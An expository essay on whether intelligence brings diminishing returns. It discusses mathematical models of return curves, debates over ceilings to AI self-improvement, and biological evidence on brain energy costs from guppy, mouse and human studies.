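# Diminishing returns to intelligence for individuals and civilizations

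## Steven Dick's claim and the meanings of diminishing returns

Diminishing returns set in when each additional unit of an input adds less than the one before. A farmer gains less from the tenth sack of fertilizer spread on a field than from the first. Something similar may hold for intelligence, the ability to reach goals by learning, reasoning and planning. A person, species or civilization that kept becoming more intelligent might gain less from each step, until the next was not worth taking. Biologists face this question when they ask why brains are the size they are, and psychologists when they ask what benefits come with very high test scores. It also arises for researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and for astronomers who wonder what a very old civilization would be like.

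Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, proposed what he called the intelligence principle in the context of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) wrote that keeping, improving and passing on knowledge and intelligence is "the central driving force of cultural evolution", though his summary calls it "a central driving force". The stronger part of the principle is his prediction that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Any society able to raise its intelligence, whether through biotechnology, genetic engineering or AI, would do so, or fail to do so "at its own peril".

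Dick gives three reasons for his claim. First, individuals, groups and societies all try to learn more because knowledge brings advantage. Second, larger brains let *Homo sapiens* outcompete the other hominids. Third, competition continues, so a society that does not increase its intelligence may lose to rivals that do, including AI. The first reason concerns an advantage from knowledge, which need not be an advantage from greater intelligence. By Dick's own account, the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, and people have learned an enormous amount in that time. The second reason is better evidence, though it shows what natural selection favoured and not what a society would choose.

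Dick applies the intelligence principle to the whole universe. He estimates that intelligence could first have evolved some 7.5 billion years ago, and in our own galaxy 4 to 5 billion years ago, so other civilizations may be vastly older than ours. Because cultural change is fast, he expects civilizations to shift away from biology early. He proposes that a technological civilization is biological for its first 100 years, a mixture of organism and machine until about 1,000, and almost certainly artificial intelligence after that. He compares a biological phase of a thousand years with a possible lifetime of a billion and concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological. Dick concedes that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he is extrapolating present trends. His conclusion depends mostly on the intelligence principle, because age alone would not make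 a civilization more intelligent.

The words "to the extent intelligence can be improved" account only for the limit where further improvement is impossible. They leave out the case where improvement is possible but its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Engineers could build every footbridge to carry a freight train, but they do not because the extra strength would not be worth the expense. Dick's reasons all concern the benefits of intelligence, but how much intelligence is worth having also depends on its drawbacks.

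### Costs and benefits

Diminishing returns to intelligence can arise in two ways. Each further unit of intelligence may take more energy, time or money to produce and run, or it may do less to help its owner reach goals. Writers often use evidence about one to support a claim about the other.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper sceptical of all-powerful machines, uses both meanings in the same discussion. It argues that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in open-ended, real-world settings, which is a claim about the benefits of intelligence. It also argues that AI systems have already absorbed most human knowledge, so further training on it will add little, which is a claim about how hard it is to make a cleverer system. Either claim could be true without the other, since a cleverer system might be extremely hard to build but worth the effort, or easy to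 build but useless.

For evolution to favor a bigger brain, the brain has to yield better thinking, and better thinking has to yield more offspring. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) observed that these two steps need not be equally efficient. His example is the mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived, who had one child.

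The term "ceiling" is ambiguous in the same way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several ceilings that might stop a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Even an optimal reasoner, he writes, would have to run experiments to gain knowledge and could still lose an unbalanced game, which limits what intelligence can do for its owner. His list also includes the best possible silicon chip and the available training data, which limit how much intelligence anyone can make.

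### Better, faster and more numerous thinkers

"More intelligence" can mean different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the three kinds of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can perform tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all.

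In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) argues that speed is no substitute for quality, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In a reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) points out that intelligence tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher. He adds that a dog with thousands of years to train might learn to play a decent game, though he admits that this is speculation. Yampolskiy is right about test scores, but this shows only that such tests measure both speed and quality.

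The returns to adding people follow a different pattern. Suppose that each of *n* people, working separately, has a chance *p* of solving some problem. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10%, ten people have a 65% chance, twenty have 88% and forty have 98.5%, so each extra person adds less. If *p* is zero, adding people doesn't help. People who cooperate can do better than this, up to a point. Yudkowsky describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet, with about 5,000 of them voting on a typical move. The team played far above the level of its best individual members but lost after 62 moves. (Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which weakens the evidence.) Some steps must also happen in order, so extra people can't do them at the same time, though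 greater speed helps. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine.

In the formulas that follow, *x* stands for the quality of thinking, with speed and numbers held fixed. Treating quality as a single variable is still a simplification. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues for a nonlinear model of AI intelligence, in which an excellent IQ score does not justify assumptions about broad capacities.

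### Three shapes of return

Returns are decreasing when each further unit of intelligence adds less than the one before, though the total may still grow without limit. The standard example is the natural logarithm, ln *x*, where the next unit adds about 1/*x*. Returns are bounded when the total approaches a ceiling, as 1 − e^(−*x*) approaches 1 without reaching it. Returns are negative when further intelligence lowers the total. The quadratic 4*x* − 0.1*x*² rises until *x* = 20 and then falls.

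| *x* | Decreasing: ln *x* | Bounded: 1 − e^(−*x*) | Turning negative: 4*x* − 0.1*x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.632 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.865 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.982 | 14.4 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.9997 | 25.6 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.9999999 | 38.4 |
| 32 | 3.47 | 1.000 (rounded) | 25.6 |

The natural logarithm of *x* rises by about 0.69 each time *x* doubles, and doubling the logarithm requires squaring *x*. A benefit that grows this way has no upper limit, but it reaches 20 only when *x* is about 485 million. Usage of "diminishing" varies. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, reserves the term for functions that grow more slowly than every root of *x*.

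Yampolskiy uses the example of checkers, where the benefit of intelligence is clearly bounded. Once a program has worked out optimal play, a more intelligent player gains nothing. Negative returns are a stronger claim than people sometimes realize, because on the benefit curve they mean that the owner would do worse with the extra intelligence even if it took no resources to acquire.

A run of shrinking gains fits both decreasing and bounded returns, and Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree on this point. Walsh imagines an AI system that repeatedly improves itself, each time by half as much as the time before, and concludes that it will never more than double its intelligence. If it starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, the total approaches 200 but never reaches it. (If the first gain were 100, the limit would be 300.) Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and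 so on, whose terms also shrink towards zero but whose sum has no limit. One third plus one quarter is more than a half, as is the sum of the next four terms and of the eight after those, and this grouping can continue forever, adding more than a half each time.

Both are right about the arithmetic. Yampolskiy shows that shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling, but not that the gains of any actual mind follow the harmonic series. The series also grows so slowly that the absence of a ceiling may matter little, since its sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20.

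Ord works out where the border lies between shrinking steps that add up without limit and those whose sum has a ceiling. Steps of 1/*n* have no ceiling, but steps of 1/*n*^1.01 do. After a thousand steps the two sums are 7.49 and 7.25, and few people would guess from these figures that the second can never pass 101. A record of past gains therefore cannot by itself show that a ceiling exists, so anyone who claims there is one has to name a cause.

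Whether returns to intelligence are decreasing also depends on the units of measurement, so the claim is not definite until its author specifies them. A chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines the odds of winning. The same progress in chess programs is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in the odds, as Ord points out, and in general one natural scale can show increasing returns where another shows decreasing ones. Taking logarithms cannot create a ceiling, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, but other changes of measure can. For example, the average time between a machine's failures may rise towards infinity while its share of correct answers rises only towards 100%.

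### When to stop

The decision to stop does not depend on the scale used for intelligence. An agent gains from more intelligence as long as the next unit brings more than it costs, so with curves like these it does best to stop where marginal benefit equals marginal cost. Benefit and cost must be measured in the same unit, but relabelling the possible minds does not change which of them yields the largest surplus. Cost includes whatever the same resources would have brought elsewhere. Yudkowsky notes that a rational agent shifts its investments until the last unit put into each brings roughly the same return.

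Suppose a society values intelligence at 100 ln *x* a year and pays 5 a year for each unit of *x*. The next unit adds roughly 100/*x* in value, which equals its price when *x* is 20. The society does best to stop there, with a benefit of 300, a cost of 100 and a surplus of 200. At 40 units, the benefit would be 369 but the cost would be 200, so the surplus would fall to 169. If the price halves to 2.5, the best stopping point moves to 40. The society then has twice the intelligence for the same total cost of 100, and its surplus rises to 269.

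The answer depends heavily on the shape of the benefit curve. With a bounded benefit of 100(1 − e^(−*x*)), halving the price from 5 to 2.5 moves the stopping point only from 3.0 to 3.7, because the society already had 95% of the maximum benefit. Total spending falls from 15 to about 9. With the quadratic, multiplied by five to make it roughly comparable, the stopping point moves from 15 to 17.5, and it would reach only 20 if intelligence were free. If the benefit grew as the square root of *x*, the stopping point would quadruple and spending would double. Yudkowsky makes the same point with lighting. A household whose rooms are already as bright as it likes will spend less on light when bulbs become more efficient, but cheaper light can also lead people to buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

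Flattening alone, then, is no reason to stop permanently. If the price of intelligence halved every century, the society with the logarithmic benefit would double its intelligence every century, even though each added unit would bring a smaller gain. The society with the bounded benefit would also keep adding intelligence, about 0.7 of a unit per century, for almost no further benefit. Dick's principle amounts to claiming that the next unit stays worth its cost all the way to the limit of what is possible. His appeal to competition is one way to defend that claim, since a rival's progress can keep the next unit valuable even when its absolute benefit is close to zero.

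## What a large brain costs in energy, growth and lifespan

The main drawback of intelligence for an animal is the extra food it requires. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, and energy used by the brain is not available for growth, breeding or repair. Biologists know a good deal about these demands, but most of their evidence concerns the size of brains rather than their abilities. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, consider brain size a fair stand-in for intelligence when comparing species. But breeding experiments have produced mice that learn faster without having larger brains.

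### Where the energy goes

An adult human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. The energy figure comes from measuring how much oxygen the blood loses in the brain. The physiologist Seymour Kety used such measurements to estimate that the whole brain consumes about 50 millilitres of oxygen a minute, according to *Where Is the Oxygen?*

Neurons use much of this energy to pump ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A neuron keeps the concentration of sodium ions lower inside than outside. When it fires, or when a signal reaches it across a synapse (the junction between two neurons), channels in its membrane open and sodium flows in. Molecular pumps then push the sodium back out, using ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. The pumps have to run even when the neuron is inactive, because some sodium always leaks in.

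Researchers still disagree about exactly how the brain's energy use is divided. *Synapses* describes an early budget for the rat's cortex that assigned 47% to action potentials (the electrical pulses that travel along nerve fibres), 34% to currents in the receiving neurons, 13% to keeping resting cells charged, and 6% to recycling chemical messengers and moving calcium. The budget relied on data from the giant nerve fibres of squid, which let in far more sodium than they need. In mammals, the sodium that enters during an action potential is only 25% above the theoretical minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a review from July 2026, puts about 80% of the brain's energy use at synapses.

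Neurons also need energy for upkeep. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that about 45% of the brain's baseline energy is not used for signalling. To find out where it goes, the team kept slices of brain from ten-day-old rats alive, blocked one process at a time and measured how much less oxygen the slice used. Constantly rebuilding two kinds of protein scaffolding inside the cells took 25% and 22%, and making fats took 18%. Making proteins took too little to detect. These are shares of what a nearly silent slice of young brain consumes, so they would be smaller in a working brain. The 45% for upkeep is hard to reconcile with 80% at synapses unless much of the upkeep happens at synapses too.

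*The restless brain* reports that a mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% above its resting level. Most of the energy is therefore used whether or not the animal is thinking hard, and leaving the brain idle would save little. Getting better at a particular task need not take more energy, and practice may even reduce the amount needed. Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, measured glucose inside the neurons of living mice and found that a task used less glucose once the mice had learned it.

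The human brain's large share of the body's energy does not come from unusually hungry tissue. A gram of human brain uses only about a third as much glucose as a gram of mouse brain. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, explains the 20% by the sheer number of neurons. She divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. The number of neurons varied about 1,200-fold across the six species, but the highest glucose use per neuron was only 1.4 times the lowest. The average comes to about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or 516 for the 86 billion in a human brain. (Kety's oxygen figure works out lower, at roughly 360 kilocalories, so neither number is exact.)

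This average combines cells that use very different amounts of energy. *From fossils to mind* notes that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains roughly 80% of human neurons but uses about 10% of the brain's energy. The cerebral cortex has roughly 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60%. Herculano-Houzel's rule works for whole brains because the ratio between these two groups of neurons stays fairly constant across mammals.

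If she is right, a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, so a brain with twice as many neurons needs twice as much energy. Each gain in intelligence could still take more energy than the one before, because the next billion neurons might add less ability than the previous billion.

### How animals afford larger brains

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a richer diet allowed the gut of human ancestors to shrink, and that the energy this saved went to a larger brain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the two species use similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight, so something else in the human body must use less. Aiello and Wheeler argued that it was the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is unusually small in humans.

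If animals generally met the energy needs of large brains in this way, species with large brains for their body size should have small guts. In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested this in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After controlling for fat-free body mass, they found no evidence that species with larger brains had smaller guts or less of any other tissue that uses a lot of energy. Species with larger brains did tend to have less body fat. The researchers interpret fat and brains as two ways to avoid starvation, since an animal can either store energy on its body or be good at finding more food.

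Heldstab and colleagues report support for the trade-off between brain and gut in guppies, cichlid fish, frogs and toads, but little or none in birds, bats, primates or mammals as a whole. Huang, Yu and Liao (2018), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, suggest that gut bacteria complicate the trade-off. Bacteria break down food that their host cannot digest, so two guts of the same size may deliver different amounts of energy.

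Comparisons between species also do not show whether such a trade-off exists among living people. Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, scanned 70 young South Asian women. Their statistical model estimated the effect of investment in the brain as −0.41 on lean tissue and −0.56 on fat, both in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But the 95% confidence intervals ran from −1.13 to 0.23 and from −2.46 to 2.28, so the data are also compatible with no trade-off. The team could not measure the gut itself because it moves too much during a scan.

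Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik proposed a broader version, the expensive-brain hypothesis, in which an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy, using less for other things, or both. Several findings fit the idea that larger brains come with a larger energy supply. Mammals that eat fruit, insects or meat tend to have larger brains than those that eat grass or leaves. People use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than the other great apes do, which is more than even Herculano-Houzel's figure for the energy used by the whole brain. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that raw food yields so little energy per hour of feeding that a great ape cannot support both its large body and a human number of neurons.

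The supply also has to be steady, since even a short interruption can damage the brain. During starvation the body can turn fat into ketones, a substitute fuel, but these meet only 60 to 70% of the brain's needs. Heldstab and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller brains for their size than their relatives. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* found that two groups of rodents living high in the mountains had smaller brains than their lowland counterparts, as would also be expected if oxygen and fuel limit brain size.

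There is evidence that larger-brained animals save energy on flight and reproduction. Migratory birds have smaller brains than sedentary ones, and the further a species migrates, the smaller its brain. Across mammals and birds, larger-brained species grow more slowly and breed later and less often. Isler and van Schaik suggest in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that how well each species avoids the drawbacks of a large brain may explain most of the variation in relative brain size among living primates.

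The expensive-brain hypothesis fits more of the evidence than its predecessor, partly because it is harder to refute. It allows so many ways of meeting a large brain's energy needs that the absence of any one trade-off is only weak evidence against it. All these comparisons are also between species that differ in diet, habitat and ancestry as well as brain size, so they cannot show what would happen to an animal if its brain grew and little else about its circumstances changed.

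### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues ran that experiment on guppies, small freshwater fish, using the descendants of wild fish from Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing it, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then weighed the parents' brains and compared each with the weight expected for a fish of that length. They bred the next large-brained generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their length, and the next small-brained generation from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest. The team did this with three separate stocks of 75 pairs, each of which gave rise to one large-brained and one small-brained line. A difference that appears in all three stocks is unlikely to be due to chance in which fish bred.

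Brain size changed quickly. After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9% larger than the small-brained lines, and the difference was 13.8% in a sample of third-generation males. The gap then widened little, if at all. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6% in the fourth generation and about 12.5% in the fifth. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports 15.4% in the fifth, and an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons. Adult body size stayed the same.

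The experiments compare large-brained fish with small-brained fish and include no unselected fish in between. Two brain sizes are enough to show whether a larger brain brings a gain or a loss, but showing whether the gain shrinks as brains get larger would require at least three.

#### What the large-brained fish gained

The first evidence about ability came from a learning test. The researchers put a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and placed food beside one of them. Later they showed the cards without food and recorded which way each fish swam first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that this showed better learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and that large-brained fish might have been hungrier or seen the symbols better.

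Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish had no other food during the experiment, so all of them must have eaten during the trials. A separate test found no difference between large-brained and small-brained lines in how readily females fed. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no preference for four symbols over two. The reply is more convincing about hunger than about eyesight, since a fish whose whole brain is larger also has more brain tissue for vision. The team also reported that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to reach females faster than small-brained males did. But brain size did not predict how 96 females learned a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, as reported in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*.

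*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether larger brains help fish stay alive. The researchers put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams and later added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild. After 13 weeks with the predator, 50.2% of the large-brained females were alive, against 43.6% of the small-brained ones. Among males the figures were 38.3% and 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that large-brained females were better at evading the predator. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have cancelled any advantage by making them easier to see.

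This experiment measured survival, not ability, so the link to intelligence is an inference. The conditions also favored large brains in one respect, because the researchers fed the fish nearly as much as they would eat every day. In a river where food is short, the extra brain tissue might be a greater disadvantage.

#### What they lost

The large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 8% in females and 20% in males, which is the trade-off Aiello and Wheeler had proposed for humans. They also produced fewer offspring. This is the most direct disadvantage under natural selection, which would favor the cleverer fish only if they survived well enough to make up the difference.

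A smaller gut might still support a larger brain if the fish ate more or digested better. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, counted the pellets the fish ate and measured the energy left in their faeces. They found no significant difference between large-brained and small-brained fish in either. But the test was not very sensitive. Large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets per feeding and small-brained females 37.4, but the figures varied so much between tanks that chance could explain the gap. The digestion measurements came from only 12 pooled samples.

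The same experiment did find that large-brained females grew more slowly over their first ten weeks, mostly near the beginning. By week six they were significantly shorter than small-brained females. Males showed no such effect. The large-brained and small-brained fish were the same size at two years old, but the delay can still matter because a young guppy's survival and age at maturity depend heavily on its size.

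Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016), in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, paired 30 large-brained fish with 30 small-brained ones and swapped a single scale between the fish in each pair. They scored the inflammation around the foreign scale over the next eight days. Small-brained fish reacted more strongly, which the researchers took as a sign of better innate immunity, the body's general defence against anything foreign. Three weeks later they repeated the swap to test adaptive immunity, which learns to recognize a particular invader, and brain size made no difference.

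The largest drawback was a shorter life. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) reports on 60 fish kept in separate tanks, with plenty of food and no predators, until they died. The large-brained fish, whose brains were about 12% larger, lived 1,044 days on average, about 18% less than the 1,274 days of the small-brained fish. (The abstract gives 22%, which is how much longer the small-brained fish lived.) The effect was similar in both sexes and appeared in all three pairs of lines.

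The two experiments on survival seem to conflict because they measured different dangers. In a tank without predators, a guppy gains nothing from being better at avoiding them and lives until its body fails. With a pike cichlid in the water, about half the fish died within months, long before old age could matter. Neither result shows the net effect of a larger brain on how many descendants a wild guppy leaves.

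Energy also may not explain the losses. The large-brained fish did not eat detectably more, and by 2019 the team had not measured their metabolic rates. Brains and immune systems share some signalling molecules, so selecting for one could alter the other without any competition for energy. Aiello herself, quoted in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, was wary of extending the first guppy results to other species and asked for similar work on mammals such as mice.

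### Mice that learned faster without larger brains

Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, experimented on mice that their laboratory had bred over many generations for a high or low basal metabolic rate (the energy an animal uses at rest) rather than for brain size. The high-rate mice had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys than the low-rate mice, but their brains were not significantly larger.

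The high-rate mice nonetheless learned faster than the other mice to go to the one of two bottles that held sugar water, and to avoid a bottle with a bitter taste. The researchers checked that the high-rate mice were not simply more active and did not drink more of the sweetened water. In slices of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, connections between the high-rate animals' neurons also strengthened more after stimulation. Strengthening these connections is thought to be one of the main ways brains store what they learn.

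These results count against a general trade-off between brain and gut, because the better learners had larger guts. They also show that learning ability can differ without a matching difference in brain size. They are weaker evidence about what a larger brain requires, because brain size did not increase and the team compared only one high-rate line with one low-rate line. All the mice ate the same diet, so the experiment could not test Aiello and Wheeler's suggestion that better food makes a smaller gut possible. Greater ability may have required more energy here, but the high-rate mice also had to supply larger organs throughout their bodies.

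### Childhood and birth

The human brain uses its largest share of the body's energy in childhood. *From fossils to mind* puts this share at more than 60% of resting metabolism when the brain is forming connections fastest. The estimate comes from a 2014 study by the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues, who combined scans of glucose use with measurements of brain volume at different ages. They found that the share peaks at around four or five years old, even though a newborn's brain is larger relative to its body. Children grow slowly at about this age, and their growth speeds up again later, when the brain needs less energy.

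The timing suggests that the body delays growth to supply the brain with energy, as the young female guppies seem to have done. However, this is a correlation across ages, and other things also change between infancy and adolescence. It also concerns how much energy the brain uses, not how intelligent a child is, so it does not imply that more intelligent children grow more slowly than their classmates.

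Researchers also dispute why human babies are born unusually helpless for apes, with brains less than a third of adult size. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed a mechanical explanation, which he called the obstetrical dilemma. He argued that upright walking favoured a narrow pelvis while a larger brain needed a wider birth canal, so babies came to be born early, while their heads could still fit through.

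In 2012, Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged the idea that human babies are born early to fit through a narrow pelvis. They argued that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs almost as much energy as the mother's metabolism can supply. By the last months of pregnancy, a woman uses energy at about twice her basal rate, close to the most that people can keep up for long periods. Human pregnancy is also not short for a primate of our size, though it should be if babies were born early. Dunsworth and colleagues also doubted that slightly wider hips would make walking much less efficient.

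The metabolic explanation accounts better for the timing of birth than for its difficulty. If the mother's energy supply were the only limit, evolution could have widened the birth canal and spared many women obstructed labour. Supporters of a mechanical limit have since proposed other reasons why it did not, such as the need for a pelvic floor strong enough to support the organs above it. Both limits could be real, with the pelvis restricting the size of the head and the mother's metabolism restricting how long she can feed the fetus. Neither limit sets a maximum for adult brain size, because most of the human brain's growth comes after birth.

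Martin and Isler's *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution* focuses on the energy a mother provides up to weaning, first through the placenta and then through milk. If that supply limits how large her offspring's brains can grow, species in which others help to feed the mother or her young should be able to evolve larger brains. Heldstab and colleagues report that mammals fit this prediction when the father helps. Help from older siblings and other group members shows no such link with brain size, perhaps because it is less dependable and declines when food is short. Humans get both kinds of help, which may explain how they combine very large brains with a high birth rate.

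## What the size of the human brain shows about the value of intelligence

Over the past few million years, the brains of human ancestors grew much larger and then stopped growing. Some people take this as evidence that further intelligence would bring little benefit. They reason that natural selection favored intelligence because it helped our ancestors survive and have children, and that brains stopped growing when the benefits of more intelligence no longer outweighed the drawbacks. If so, more intelligence might not benefit us much either.

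The first step of the argument is fairly safe. Human brains use so much energy that they are unlikely to have grown this large without bringing some advantage, though they also do much besides reasoning. The later steps are weaker, and the first of these assumes that intelligence stopped rising when brains stopped growing.

### Did human brains stop growing, or shrink?

DeSilva and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, compiled the internal volumes of 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago. The volumes averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres and showed no sign of continued growth or of a decline over that period.

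Researchers disagree about how human brain size changed after that. DeSilva and colleagues put the average for recent people at about 1,300 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,349 in an older collection of 5,288 skulls. They conclude that human brains have shrunk by 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, or roughly 7 to 10%. In a 2021 paper, they dated most of the loss to the past 3,000 to 5,000 years.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, averaged DeSilva and colleagues' skulls within each 100-year interval and found no reduction. According to a summary from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, only 23 of the 987 skulls came from the period of the supposed reduction, and more than half came from the past century. DeSilva and colleagues replied that averaging by century gives one odd skull from a thinly sampled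 century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They added 13 skulls from the thinly sampled period and compared ice-age skulls with all later ones. The difference remained, as it did when they used other collections of modern brains. Their reply is convincing that ice-age and recent skulls differ, but less convincing about when the change happened, because the date still rests on few specimens.

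Even if brains did shrink, the cause may have little to do with thinking. Human bodies became smaller over the same period, and so did the brains of cows, pigs and other domestic animals. DeSilva and colleagues instead suggest that a large brain became less useful to each person as societies grew, because people could rely on what others knew. They compare this with ants, whose brains have shrunk in some highly social species.

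Brain size is also a poor guide to differences in ability among humans. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, so brain size would account for only about 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in ability. Ability could have risen or fallen considerably while the average brain stayed the same size.

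### When improving one ability harms another

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why evolution had not already improved memory or attention if a drug or a small genetic change can do so. They answered that mental abilities compete with each other, so that beyond some point increasing one reduces another.

Hills and Hertwig describe a possible trade-off between memory and generalization. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because he noticed every change of expression and a face never looked the same twice. Hills and Hertwig suggest that remembering every detail makes it harder to pick out what matters. This is plausible, but one unusual man is weak evidence for it, since his mind may have differed from other people's in many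 ways. Bostrom and colleagues mention an experiment in which mice engineered to have better memories also became more sensitive to pain. This side effect was on something other than thinking, but it might have been enough to keep the change from spreading in the wild.

Their other main case concerns concentration. Suppose that working on a task for *t* seconds yields a reward of 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), so that most of the reward comes early, and that switching to a new task takes 5 seconds. The average reward per second, (1 − e^(−0.6*t*))/(*t* + 5), is highest when a person switches after about 2.9 seconds. Switching after 1 second yields 28% less, and switching after 10 seconds yields 36% less. A drug that lengthened everyone's concentration would therefore help the easily distracted and harm people who were already near the best value.

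Some experiments fit this pattern. In one, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine helped low scorers on a test of finding remote word associations, but high scorers did worse on the drug. Chance can produce part of such a pattern, because people who score unusually high once tend to score lower the next time. The model also describes concentration, not intelligence. A more intelligent person would be better at judging when to switch, and nothing in the model suggests that this judgement could become too good.

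Hills and Hertwig conclude that if two abilities each have diminishing returns and evolution has already struck the best balance between them, improving one further will lose more in the other than it gains. This follows if the two abilities compete for something fixed, such as space in the brain, and if gains and losses are measured by their past effect on reproduction.

*Evolutionary and differential psychology*, a 2013 review, reaches nearly the opposite view, finding very few circumstances in which higher cognitive ability is not an advantage. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* reports that a single general factor typically accounts for around 40% of the variation across a set of tests. This correlation is evidence against strong trade-offs between abilities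 but does not rule them out. Rich people tend to have both larger houses and more expensive cars than poor people, though everyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car. Similarly, people whose brains work better overall could score higher on every test while still facing trade-offs between abilities. If so, a general improvement could raise both memory and generalization, even though improving memory alone would not raise generalization.

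### When people can improve on evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a test for deciding when to defer to evolution's stopping point. The 2021 version of the test is a question about any proposed enhancement: if it would be beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" A good answer removes one reason for suspicion, though the enhancement may still fail. When there is no good answer, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution because the change may have a hidden drawback.

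Greater intelligence may be worth having now even if it wasn't when the human brain evolved, because conditions have changed. Food was often scarce for our ancestors, so a brain that used more energy could be fatal, whereas many people today would gladly burn more calories in exchange for more mental energy. Caesarean sections have made a baby's large head less dangerous. Reading and formal mathematics also matter far more than they did to hunter-gatherers, and natural selection has had little time to improve our aptitude for them. Bostrom and colleagues are more wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and researchers do not fully understand its other functions.

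A second kind of answer is that evolution could not produce the design. It had no way to make silicon chips, for example. It can get stuck with a design that any small change would make worse. The human appendix may be an example, because a smaller one is more prone to dangerous infection, which keeps selection from gradually shrinking it to nothing. Evolution can also be slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 29 years per generation, that is nearly 270,000 years, almost as long as our species has existed.

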